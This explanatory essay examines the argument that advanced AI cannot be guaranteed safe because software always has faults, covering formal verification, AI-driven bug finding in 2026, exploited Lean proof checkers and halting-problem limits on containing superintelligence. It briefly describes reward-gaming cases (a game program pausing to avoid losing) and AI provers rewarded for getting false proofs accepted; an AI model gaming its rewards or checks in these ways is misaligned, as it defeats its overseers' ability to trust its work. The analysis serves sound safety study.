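# Can Advanced AI Be Expected to Behave as Intended When Software Is Never Perfect?

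## What is the argument from imperfect software?

The argument from imperfect software is used in AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Programmers commonly find that large programs still contain faults (defects in code or design, also called bugs) after years of testing and repair. Since advanced AI is also software, the argument is that nobody will ever be able to guarantee that it behaves as its makers intend, and that a single lapse could be disastrous if the AI is powerful enough.

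Its best-known advocate is Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety and security. His concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*, a June 2024 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, the host asked him how likely such an AI was to destroy human civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy said the question came down to the chance of creating "the most complex software ever on the first try with zero bugs" and keeping it that way for a century or more. He compared the task to building a perpetual motion machine. He still held this view on 1 September 2026, when he told the podcast The Great Simplification that the goal was a safety machine that never makes a mistake, however advanced the AI becomes and whoever attacks it. He did not think that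 was "a property of complex software systems".

An early written version of the argument is milder. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016; the second author's name is a joke) granted that engineers can find and fix most serious errors in a complicated program and produce a product fit for its purpose. They doubted that the same method would work for a superintelligence. Software companies find many faults by releasing an almost finished program to willing users and waiting for complaints, and nobody should test a superintelligence that way. They thought the most anyone could hope for was a "probabilistically safe" system.

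### The premises

In *Why They Disagree*, three management scholars, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), break down the 2024 version of the argument. They used language models to extract chains of reasoning about AI risk from nearly 500 episodes of Fridman's podcast. Two models worked independently, and a third merged their results. Two doctoral students checked a sample of 200 chains, and both accepted 196 of them without reservation.

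For Yampolskiy the method yields eight premises. He stated seven of them aloud:

- Perpetual motion is impossible.
- Permanent control of a superintelligence is a task of the same kind.
- AI systems keep learning, will eventually modify themselves, and will meet hostile people.
- Existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, allow no second chance.
- Guaranteeing permanent safety is equivalent to creating the most complex software ever with zero bugs and keeping it at zero for a hundred years or more.
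- Formal verification, a computer-checked proof that a program meets its specification, can approach certainty but never reach it.
- A self-modifying system can store parts of its code outside itself, which defeats any guarantee about its properties.

Koçak and colleagues inferred the eighth premise, that nobody has ever built a complex software system and kept it free of bugs indefinitely. The inference looks safe, because Yampolskiy agreed later in the same interview that there is always a bug, and the 2016 paper states flatly that all programs have bugs. But the argument needs a premise about the future, and the inferred one is about the past.

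Self-modification and hostile people would be worries even if the original code were faultless. Without them, the argument from imperfect software has four premises:

1. Complex software always has faults.
2. Advanced AI is complex software, perhaps the most complex anyone will have made.
3. Some of its faults will show in its behaviour as failures, occasions on which the system does something other than what its makers intended.
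4. One such failure, in a powerful enough system, may be beyond repair.

The first premise covers only complex software. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) concedes that engineers can verify a simple tic-tac-toe program from its source code, and he calls such a program fully controllable and safe. He limits his academic case to the hardest variant, a superintelligence that repeatedly redesigns itself, and leaves the easier ones to future work. The comparison with perpetual motion does not establish when a program becomes too large to prove correct, because the laws of physics forbid perpetual motion, whereas the case against faultless software, as he put it to Fridman, rests largely on experience. Some theorists look for a comparable law in undecidability, the fact that no single procedure can correctly answer certain yes-or-no questions about every program.

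The third premise is that any bug threatens safety. It is not listed among the eight, but the word "equivalent" implies it, because if permanent safety requires zero bugs, then any bug is a threat. This is a strong assumption, since many faults in ordinary programs do nothing worse than misplace a button, and some have no visible effect. Yampolskiy comes closest to defending it in the interview when he says that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will eventually run into a problem, even if verification has made it 99.9 per cent reliable.

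A century at that rate comes to about N = 3.2 × 10¹⁸ decisions. If each fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−pN). For a 50% chance of a century without failure, p can be at most about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁹, or one failure in 4.6 quintillion decisions. No one could hope to confirm such a rate by testing. The calculation assumes that failures occur independently and at a constant rate, and it counts trivial and disastrous failures equally.

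Yampolskiy supports the fourth premise by contrasting AI with ordinary computer security. When someone hacks an account, the owner can get a new password and a new credit card, but humanity could not be replaced if advanced AI destroyed it. Whether advanced AI offers only one chance is among the most disputed points in the debate.

### Three conclusions

People draw three conclusions from these premises, often in one breath, and they need different amounts of support.

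The most modest claim is that nobody will be able to prove that an advanced AI always does what its makers intend. Yampolskiy's academic work mainly defends this claim. The 2020 paper says that "Safer AI" may be possible but denies that anyone can reach 100 per cent safety, and the abstract of the journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, claims only that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". A lack of certainty is not enough to predict how an AI will behave, just as a bridge that no one has proved sound may stand for centuries.

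The stronger conclusion, that imperfect behaviour is the default and people should expect an advanced AI to depart from what was intended at least sometimes, depends on the premise that faults show in behaviour. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker proposed a general rule: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." They based it on a timeline of sixteen failures between 1959 and 2016, which is weak evidence. Ten of the sixteen date from the last two years of the timeline, but more AI systems in use and more reporters writing about them would produce that pattern whatever the rate of failure. The list also counts both a Go program's single lost game and a fatal car crash as failures. However, the rule is easy to satisfy because an occasional minor failure is enough. For example, one forecast they derived from it is that joke-writing software will sometimes fail to be funny.

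The third conclusion, catastrophe, is the furthest from the premises. Fridman introduced Yampolskiy as someone who puts the chance that AI eventually destroys civilisation at 99.99 per cent, with many more nines to follow. Asked about his 99 per cent figure on The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy explained that it "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence" and that the nines do not measure any property of a model. He added that once such a system exists, it is a question of time before it decides to do something with us. That last step is a claim about what an uncontrolled superintelligence would do, not about software faults, and his own 2020 paper says that losing control to AI does not necessarily mean existential risk.

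Yampolskiy's argument relies on a further premise from the same paper, that there is no such thing as partial safety where the survival of humanity is at stake. Fridman objected that it is "a big leap" from getting a system to do something unintended to getting it to hurt billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that damage is proportionate to capability, so the failures of today's systems do only limited harm, but a system able to affect all of humanity would fail on that scale. His reply addresses how bad a failure could be, but not how many failures would be anywhere near that bad.

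### How a trained model is made and run

The leading AI systems of 2026 are trained models. Their behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training rather than from handwritten rules, which complicates the premise that advanced AI is complex software.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a very long calculation. It converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them over many rounds, and produces a list of probabilities, one for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The adjustable numbers in the calculation are called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. A programmer can write a bare version of the calculation in a few hundred lines of code, but it produces gibberish without the right weights.

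At the start the weights are random. The training code gives the model a passage of text, compares the model's probabilities with the word that really came next, and computes a loss L, a number that is high when the model gave the true word a low probability. For every weight w the code then works out the slope ∂L/∂w, which tells it whether a slightly larger or smaller value would have reduced the loss, and moves the weight a little in the better direction:

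w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. After trillions of words the model continues text well.

Developers train the model further on tasks because continuing text well is not enough to make it a useful assistant. They place it in test environments, which are simulated workspaces such as a folder of broken program files with a command line, and let it attempt the task. Reward code scores the attempt. It may run checks on the repaired program or use a grade from a second model trained on human ratings. The training code then adjusts the weights to make the kinds of output that earned high rewards more likely. Developers also use similar environments to examine a model before release, without changing its weights.

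When training ends, developers freeze the weights and copy them to the computers that will answer users. Serving code puts the developer's standing instructions before the user's message. It then runs the model, picks one of the more likely next words and adds it to the text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. If the model works as an agent, more code carries out the commands it writes.

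An AI product is ordinary code around a mass of learned numbers, called weights. People, or AI systems working for them, write the training code, the reward code, the test environments and the serving code, and a reader can check any line against its purpose. The weights have no lines to check in this way. Yampolskiy described them in the 2026 interview as a large matrix of numbers in which a researcher may find one cell that responds to faces and still not know how the network as a whole reaches a decision. The surrounding code is complex software and no doubt has the usual faults, but it is less obvious what a fault in the weights would be.

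### Three gaps between intention and behaviour

An email junk filter can illustrate the ways a trained system can depart from what its makers intended. Suppose a company intends its customers to see the mail they need without having to sort through the rest. Its engineers turn this intention into a specification, an exact statement of what the system must and must not do. The filter must move a message to the junk folder if the recipient would mark it as junk, and leave every other message in the inbox. The engineers train a model on millions of messages, labeled by whether recipients marked them as junk, and write serving code that should move a message to the junk folder when the model's estimated probability of junk is above 0.95.

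An implementation gap occurs when code departs from its specification. For example, a programmer types 0.59 where the design has 0.95, and customers start to lose ordinary mail. The model and the specification are both fine. This is a bug in the traditional sense, and anyone who compares the code with the design can find it and fix it in a minute.

A specification gap is a difference between what a specification says and what was intended. For example, many customers mark their bank's fraud warnings as junk because most of them are false alarms. A filter that perfectly met a specification to hide whatever customers mark as junk would hide all the warnings, including a genuine one. Comparing the code with the specification, however rigorously, would not reveal the problem, because the two agree. AI researchers have often found this gap in the rewards they write. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker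 list a simulated bicycle that circled its target, a game-playing program that paused the game to avoid losing, and a football program that kept touching the ball to collect credit for possession.

In a learning gap, the learned behaviour matches neither the specification nor the intention. For example, if nearly all the Portuguese messages in the training data happened to be junk, training may produce weights that treat Portuguese itself as a sign of junk. The filter would then remove letters from a customer's aunt in Lisbon. This breaks the specification, because the customer would never have marked those letters as junk, and nobody at the company wanted it either. The code may have no errors to fix, so the engineers have to discover the pattern by testing, then train again on different examples or find some way to correct the weights.

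Yampolskiy's phrase "zero bugs" means that the AI behaves as intended only if it covers all three gaps (specification, implementation and learning), although the everyday meaning of "bug" fits the implementation gap best. The long record of faulty software is good evidence that implementation and specification gaps are hard to avoid. It is weaker evidence about the learning gap, because most of the programs in that record did not learn.

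The intention can itself be unclear. Yampolskiy gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" The car could stop immediately in the middle of the highway, pull over at the first safe spot, or guess that the passenger needs a restroom and drive on to a rest stop. In his last variant, the car stops at a gym without being asked, because the passenger would benefit from a workout. Engineers could specify any of these behaviors, but passengers would disagree about which one they had meant.

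### The main positions

Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence but would keep narrow tools, such as programs that predict how proteins fold. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, expects capability to grow gradually and engineers to make AI safer by repeated refinement, as they did with turbojets. Koçak and colleagues attribute his dispute with Yampolskiy over zero-bug software to this forecast, and say the dispute would end if the two agreed on how gradually AI will advance. The investor Marc Andreessen finds it contradictory to describe an AI as capable enough to destroy the world but limited enough for code bugs to derail it.

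Others think that control is achievable, at least in part. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a group that includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes that AI systems come with an explicit safety specification and a proof that they meet it. Yampolskiy also quotes several optimists in his 2020 paper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, considered the problem solvable in principle and said he would feel relaxed about it given 200 years and no penalty for failing. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, thinks that the lack of a solution so far is only weak evidence that none exists. Tobias Baumann, who studies risks of future suffering, estimated a probability of about 80 per cent that advanced AI will share its operators' goals, at least in a narrow sense. Yampolskiy reported in 2026 that some people accept his point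 about software but expect to use AI to make AI safe.

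## Can any software be shown to have no faults?

The premise that complex software always has faults rests mostly on experience, and that experience grew a great deal in 2026, when AI models became good enough at reading code to search for faults on a scale no human team could manage. They found thousands, many in programs that experts had been examining for years.

### Fault finding in 2026

Mozilla makes its Firefox browser hard to attack by running every website in a separate compartment and employing a team to attack its own code. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the Firefox team first scanned the browser with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and fixed 22 security-sensitive faults in version 148. The team then tried an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which identified 271 vulnerabilities, meaning faults that an attacker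 could exploit. Finding even one would have been an emergency in 2025. The team fixed all 271 in version 150.

Mozilla concluded that the "defects are finite" and that developers will soon be able to find them all. Its main evidence is that an elite human researcher could have found every defect the model found. Firefox's engineers also build it in separate modules so that people can reason about each part. Mozilla concedes in a footnote that this could change if AI writes more of the code and people stop understanding it.

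Every program has a finite number of faults, but a long list of fixes is not enough to show that developers can find them all.

Even more flaws were found in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes one run of an automated system that confirmed 948 vulnerabilities and wrote a patch for each. All of them would let someone with a limited account on a machine take wider control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's coding tool to find a kernel flaw that had gone unnoticed for that long.

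Security researchers list publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in a shared catalogue called CVE. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the list for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. The date varies slightly between trackers. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives counts of 100,222 from the security company VulnCheck and 97,664 from the website CVE.ICU, which had 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. VulnCheck also finds that attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of the listed flaws, a share that has held steady.

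Repairs can cause new problems. In one week of November, outages struck Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and Apple. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘The whole internet screams at once’* that Americans filed 6.4 million complaints that week with Downdetector, a service that tracks outages. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that many of that month's problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The US government saw no sign that the outages were linked.

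In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team blamed botched patches for outages at several banks and at the National Security Agency. Forlini also reports that Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said staff cannot always test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers move quickly once a flaw is known. But Downdetector's research chief told Gioino that the cluster of outages was partly a coincidence and that the trend in outages was downward. The evidence is mostly what officials and executives told reporters, so it is hard to say how many of the outages came from patches. If even a few did, developers cannot assume that each repair reduces the number of faults.

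### How many faults are left?

The number of faults that people find depends on how hard they look. Between versions 6.9 and 6.19 of the Linux kernel, researchers found around 500 vulnerabilities per release. TechSpot (2026) reports that the figure has since climbed to nearly 2,000 and attributes the increase to AI. The kernel is unlikely to have suddenly become four times worse. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's count for all software rose from 5,045 disclosures in January to 10,740 in August, which also may not mean that software got worse.

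A falling count would be just as hard to interpret. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs in November that the number of AI-prompted patches had peaked. Steinhauer likewise expects discoveries to follow a bell curve and slow down as developers fix the underlying problems. That may be right, but today's models may also be running out of faults they can find, and the next model may start the count climbing again. Firefox's count rose from 22 to 271 in two versions because the team switched to a better model.

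Engineers can estimate how many faults a program contains with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, put them back and see what share of a second catch is marked. Engineers search the same program twice, separately, and see what share of the faults found in the second search were also found in the first.

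Suppose one search finds 300 faults, another finds 200, and 60 faults appear on both lists. The 300-fault search caught 60 of the other search's 200, or 30 per cent. If those 200 are a fair sample of all the faults, then the 300-fault search also caught about 30 per cent of all the faults. So the total N is about:

N ≈ (300 × 200) / 60 = 1,000

Together the searches found 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 different faults, which leaves about 560 unfound.

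The weak point in this estimate is its assumption of a fair sample. Some faults are easier to find than others, and two searches tend to find the same easy ones. Suppose the program really has 2,000 faults, of which 600 are easy to find and 1,400 are hard. One search finds 270 easy faults and 30 hard ones, and the other finds 130 easy and 70 hard. If the searches are otherwise unrelated, they should share about 270 × 130 / 600 = 58.5 easy faults and 30 × 70 / 1,400 = 1.5 hard ones, for a total of 60. The engineers see the same numbers as before (300, 200 and 60) and again estimate 1,000 faults, which is half the true number. They estimate that 560 faults remain, when 1,560 do. Faults that neither search can detect don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

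The error can be in the opposite direction if the two teams deliberately search different parts of the program, because their findings will then overlap too little. AI models' findings are more likely to overlap too much, since developers train the models on much the same code and reports of past faults.

The Linux findings allow a rough version of this estimate. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* that about a third of the flaws found in OpenAI's run were already under public discussion. If OpenAI's list were a fair sample, everyone else combined would have found only about a third of the kernel's flaws of this type. Faults that are hard to find would make the real share lower.

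Some faults are hard to find because nothing visibly goes wrong. A common automated method, called fuzzing, feeds a program millions of odd inputs and watches for crashes. It works well for faults that cause crashes, but it would miss a payroll program that runs normally and pays everyone a day late. Programmers call this a logic bug, meaning that the software breaks one of the unwritten rules for how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) confirms that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The company tested four ways of using language models to look for them and found that the simplest worked best. Such models will reduce the number of hidden faults, but no search can show that none remain.

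### How a proof can cover every input

Formal verification takes a different route. Instead of trying inputs one by one, engineers reason about all of them at once.

A function that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, can be proved to meet its specification, which requires the result to be at least as large as each input and equal to one of them. If a ≥ b, the code returns a, which meets both requirements. Otherwise b is larger, and the code returns b, which also meets them. Every possible pair falls into one of these two cases, so the proof covers all of them, even though 64-bit numbers form about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, far too many to test.

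A proof shows only that software meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. For example, engineers might want a function that returns the largest of its inputs. If they require the result to be at least as large as every input but forget to require that it equal one of them, a function that always returns the largest number the machine can hold will meet the specification.

Real programs need proofs with many thousands of steps. Engineers write them in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, which is a program that checks each step. Rice's theorem shows that no automatic method can decide for every program whether it is correct. This is only a limited obstacle, because engineers need a proof for just one program and can write that program so that it is easy to prove correct.

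The best-known success is seL4, the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which parts of a computer's memory. Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2009) that they had proved its C code correct, meaning that the code can do only what its specification allows. The proof rules out crashes and whole classes of common security holes. In the course of the work, they also found 144 faults in the C code, compared with 16 found by earlier testing.

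The proof of seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or about half a working day per line of C, according to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025). The Linux source tree contains about 31.4 million lines of code, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). At the seL4 rate, a proof of all of it would take about 72,000 person-years. Developers also made 19,671 changes to Linux between versions 7.3 and 7.4, and each change could break part of a proof.

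Klein's team had to assume that the C compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, was correct. They also had to assume the correctness of about 600 lines of low-level assembly code, the code that starts the machine, the handling of its caches and the hardware itself. The parts that a proof assumes to be correct are called its trusted base, and a fault in any of them can undo the guarantee. Engineers can shrink the trusted base with more work. In 2013 Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed the compiler from it by proving that the machine instructions for seL4 matched the C code.

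### Where proved software still fails

Several teams have attacked proved software to see what breaks, and the results are fairly consistent.

Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested C compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, wrote random C programs, ran them through several compilers and compared the results. If two compiled versions of one program gave different answers, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years they reported more than 325 new faults, and every compiler they tried crashed on some programs and silently mistranslated others. One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of the translation correct. They found a few faults in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. They found no mistranslations in the proved parts after about six years of processor time, although the other compilers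 had many in the corresponding parts.

Distributed systems, in which several computers work together to keep shared data consistent, are harder to show free of faults. Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy examined three that had been proved correct in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) and found 16 faults. Some crashed servers or gave users wrong answers. Most were at the border between proved and unproved code, where the system deals with files, the network and its users. In one case the proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but the real network sometimes did. A few faults were in the specifications and the verification tools. None was in the proved logic that coordinates the computers.

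By 2026, AI systems could write both the program and the proof. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, gives an example in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had AI agents rebuild zlib, a widely used data compression program, as lean-zip. The agents wrote a readable version in Lean, ran zlib's existing tests on it, then stated and proved its main properties. The central theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte with lean-zip and then decompressing the result returns exactly the original data.

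In April 2026 a programmer set an AI agent to attack the program, and published the results in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up when it learned that the code "had no bugs". The agent, a version of Claude, launched 16 fuzzing programs against six parts of the software. It also wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib, and used tools that detect improper memory use. The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours.

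They found no memory faults in lean-zip's proved code. Memory faults occur when a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for it, and attackers have exploited them in zlib for decades. The agent, still unaware of the proofs, called the code one of the most memory-safe it had analysed.

It did find two faults elsewhere. One was in lean-zip's file reader, which had not been proved correct. A ZIP file begins with information about its contents, including their size, and the reader used the stated size without checking it. A malicious 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes, and lean-zip would try to allocate that much memory and crash. The standard unzip program checks the stated size first.

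The other fault was more serious because it was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs in order to run. When a program asks for room for n bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for bookkeeping. The largest number a 64-bit machine can hold is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and like a car's odometer it rolls over to zero after that. A request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes therefore came to:

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which rolls over to 23

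The Lean 4 runtime set aside about 23 bytes, and the program then tried to read a vast amount of data into them. This fault affected every version up to that time. The runtime was part of the trusted base, so the proofs about lean-zip assumed that it worked.

This is good evidence for the value of proof, but the tools were looking for crashes and memory faults, and Lean prevents many memory faults even in code that nobody has proved correct. If lean-zip produced the wrong data without crashing, fuzzing would probably not detect it. The theorem does rule out that error, but only for data that lean-zip has compressed itself. A program that returned its input unchanged, both when compressing and when decompressing, would also satisfy the theorem. Morrison's agents relied on zlib's tests to show that lean-zip behaves like zlib.

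### Faults in the checker

Trusting a proof also requires trusting the program that checks it. In Lean, the final check is done by the kernel, a core of a few thousand lines that is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. If the kernel accepts an invalid proof, anything built on that proof is no longer guaranteed to be correct.

In July 2026, the computer scientist Ramana Kumar produced a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Kumar's disproof relied on a fault he had found in the kernel, not on a number that never reaches 1.

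A Lean proof can define new types of data, sometimes with one type nested inside another. The kernel rewrote each nested definition in a simpler form and checked only the simpler form. The rewriting could drop part of the original, and Kumar hid a nonsensical expression there. He used it to derive a contradiction, and in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction, including that the Collatz conjecture is false.

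Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced the repair on 28 July and added that nanoda, an independently written checker for Lean proofs, did not have this fault. But nanoda had an unrelated fault, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Users who followed Lean's advice and ran both checkers could still have accepted a false theorem.

Lean's developers turned Kumar's trick into a public test, and Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* reports the results for 19 checkers. Fifteen rejected the false proof, two accepted it, and two gave no verdict. Of the two that accepted it, one is an older version of Lean's official checker, and the other, as its name "parse-only" suggests, only reads the file. The fifteen might not all have caught the proof in July, since their developers have had time to make repairs. Judging by their names, some of them seem to be variants of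 nanoda, so they may share its faults.

A second false proof appeared in September. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the security company made Lean accept a few lines of code as a proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years. The kernel was sound this time. Lean lets users speed up a proof by running compiled code and accepting its answer. For one text-handling function, the compiled code returned a whole sentence when the function's logical definition gave an empty string for the same request, and the company used that contradiction to "prove" the theorem. A careful reader could have spotted the problem, because Lean can list a proof's assumptions, and the list included the compiled code.

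Both false proofs were deliberate. An honest mathematician would be very unlikely to put a malformed expression in the one place the kernel did not check, so the kernel fault gives little reason to doubt earlier human proofs. It gives more reason to worry about proofs by AI systems whose training rewards them for getting proofs accepted.

### Who verifies the verifier?

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), Yampolskiy points out that a verifier, whether a person or a program, can make mistakes too. So something must verify the verifier, something else must verify that, and so on. He concludes that complete certainty about a program is impossible.

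Kumar and three colleagues built a proof checker, Candle, and proved it correct down to its machine instructions. They still needed another proof assistant, HOL4, to check that proof, and a computer to run it on. Using a checker to verify itself would not show that it is correct, because a faulty checker might miss its own faults.

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura proposes making the trusted part small and checking it in several ways. The AI that searches for a proof can be large and unreliable, because a bad proof will fail the check. Only the kernel, the program that checks the proof, has to be right, and it is short enough for people to read in full. Other programmers can write their own kernels in other languages and run the same proof through them.

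If two checkers each wrongly accept one in a million mistaken proofs, and their faults are unrelated, only about one mistaken proof in a trillion will pass both. This arithmetic works for honest mistakes but not against someone who is looking for faults. Kumar knew of one fault in each checker and exploited both in the same proof. More checkers would make that harder, because an attacker would need a fault in every one, but the protection depends on how well the checkers have been tested and how different they are.

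Yampolskiy is right that checking each verifier with another never leads to certainty. For practical purposes, the checking can stop at a small program that many people have read and tried to break. The known faults in Lean's kernel and runtime are reasons to keep improving them, but the fuzzing of CompCert and lean-zip suggests that a proved program is still less doubtful than an unproved one.

### A proof is about a model

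Even with a perfect checker, the model of the world used in a proof could be wrong. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a proof of correctness connects a program to such a model but cannot connect the model to the world.

His example was an American early-warning station in Greenland, which reported a massive Soviet missile attack in October 1960 after its radar picked up the rising moon. The designers had not allowed for the moon, so the program could have followed its specification exactly and still raised the alarm. A proof that the program met its specification would have left out the moon as well.

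Smith argued that every model must leave something out, because a model that included everything would be no easier to think about than the world. But a computer that launches missiles acts on the real world, including the parts its designers left out of their model. He therefore thought it was misleading to call a proved program "correct", since the proof shows only that the program is consistent with its specification.

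His point applies even to the machine that runs the program. Yang and colleagues found CompCert producing an instruction with a number too big for the space the processor allows. The proof had not ruled this out because CompCert's model of the processor left out the limit. Another program later in the process rejected the instruction. Memory chips can also depart from the model. Kim and colleagues showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014) that repeatedly reading one row of memory can change the data in the rows beside it. A proof that assumes memory preserves stored data does not hold on such a chip.

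Engineers can respond by adding the instruction limit to the model or by buying better memory. Smith's argument does not rule out improving a model, and writing a proof can help engineers find what the model leaves out because they have to write down their assumptions. But they cannot prove that they have thought of everything that matters. This is a modest problem for a compression program, which deals only with strings of bytes, but a bigger one for proofs about AI systems that deal with people.

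### How far AI has cut the cost

Until recently, proofs were too expensive for most software. Kleppmann explains that faults usually cost companies less than proofs would have, partly because users bear much of the damage. He also guesses that only a few hundred people in the world had the training to write proofs.

AI has quickly reduced the effort that proofs take. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a program its writer built in Lean to unpack files in Zstandard, a popular compressed format. The program depends on a table with some subtle properties, for instance that the next step from any entry for a given symbol always leads to a valid entry. Several language models could prove properties of this kind in about 20 minutes, for a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. On seL4, by contrast, the engineers had spent about ten times as long on proof as on designing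 and writing the code.

Proofs written by AI have also grown very long. Trail of Bits puts Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at 13 million lines of Lean, 65 times the length of the original seL4 proof. Unlike a mathematical theorem, whose statement stays the same for centuries, software changes every week.

The small cases do not show that a proof of something like Firefox is close. The models rewrote part of the Zstandard program to make it easier to prove correct, and their version ran ten times slower than the standard one. When the writer and a few models tried to prove that fast, hand-tuned machine code matched a Lean program, they succeeded only with tiny functions. ImperialViolet also says proofs may become disproportionately harder as systems grow. Nobody has yet used AI to prove a whole browser or a general-purpose operating system correct.

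If AI does make proofs easy to produce, the hard part will be the specification. Kleppmann expects engineers to focus on checking that the properties they proved are the ones they cared about. As a shortcut, De Moura suggests writing a slow program simple enough for anyone to see that it is right, then having AI write a fast one and prove that the two always give the same answer. This should work well for compression, sorting or arithmetic, where the simple version is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write even a very slow program that is obviously right about how an AI assistant should behave.

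## Does the theory of computation rule out guarantees for AI?

Even if engineers managed to write an exact specification for an AI assistant, they would still have to find out whether a given assistant meets it. Some researchers argue that this is impossible in principle, because mathematicians in the 1930s found limits on what any program can determine about other programs. If they are right, the argument from imperfect software is backed by a law, like the case against perpetual motion.

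### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be hard to tell which, even when a program is short enough for a programmer to read in a minute. For example, a short program can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards, check whether each is the sum of two primes (4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5), and stop at the first that isn't. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is such a sum. If it is true, the program never stops. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found a counterexample, so nobody knows whether the program stops.

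Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can answer the question for every program. Suppose someone had such a procedure, Halts(P, x), which always finishes and correctly reports whether program P stops when given input x. A programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program P and does two things:

1. It works out Halts(P, P), which is whether P stops when given its own text.
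2. If the answer is yes, it loops forever. If the answer is no, it stops.

When Contrary is given its own text, it loops forever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will loop forever. Halts is wrong either way, so no procedure can correctly predict for every program whether it will stop.

Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but no amount of waiting proves that a program will never stop.

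In 1953 Henry Rice extended Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as sending an email. A program that silently runs forever never sends an email, but some program Q does. For any program P, a programmer can write a new program that first runs P silently and then behaves like Q. The new program sends an email exactly when P stops. A procedure that could always tell whether a program sends an email would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If the program that silently runs forever has the property, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it.

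Rice's theorem applies only to a program's behaviour, not to its text. A simple procedure can always determine whether a program is longer than 100 lines or contains a command to send email.

### Harm as a halting question

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applied this reasoning to AI. The paper drew press attention when a journal published it in 2021. It assumes the best case, in which someone has written perfectly reliable rules for keeping a superintelligence from harming anyone. Applying the rules would require a procedure, Harm(R, D), that decides whether program R will harm humans when the state of the world is D.

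They then described a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and any input I, runs T on I in isolation, and harms humans once T finishes. If T never finishes, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step. A procedure that could correctly judge whether HaltHarm is harmful for every T and I would therefore solve the halting problem. No such procedure exists, so Harm cannot work for every program.

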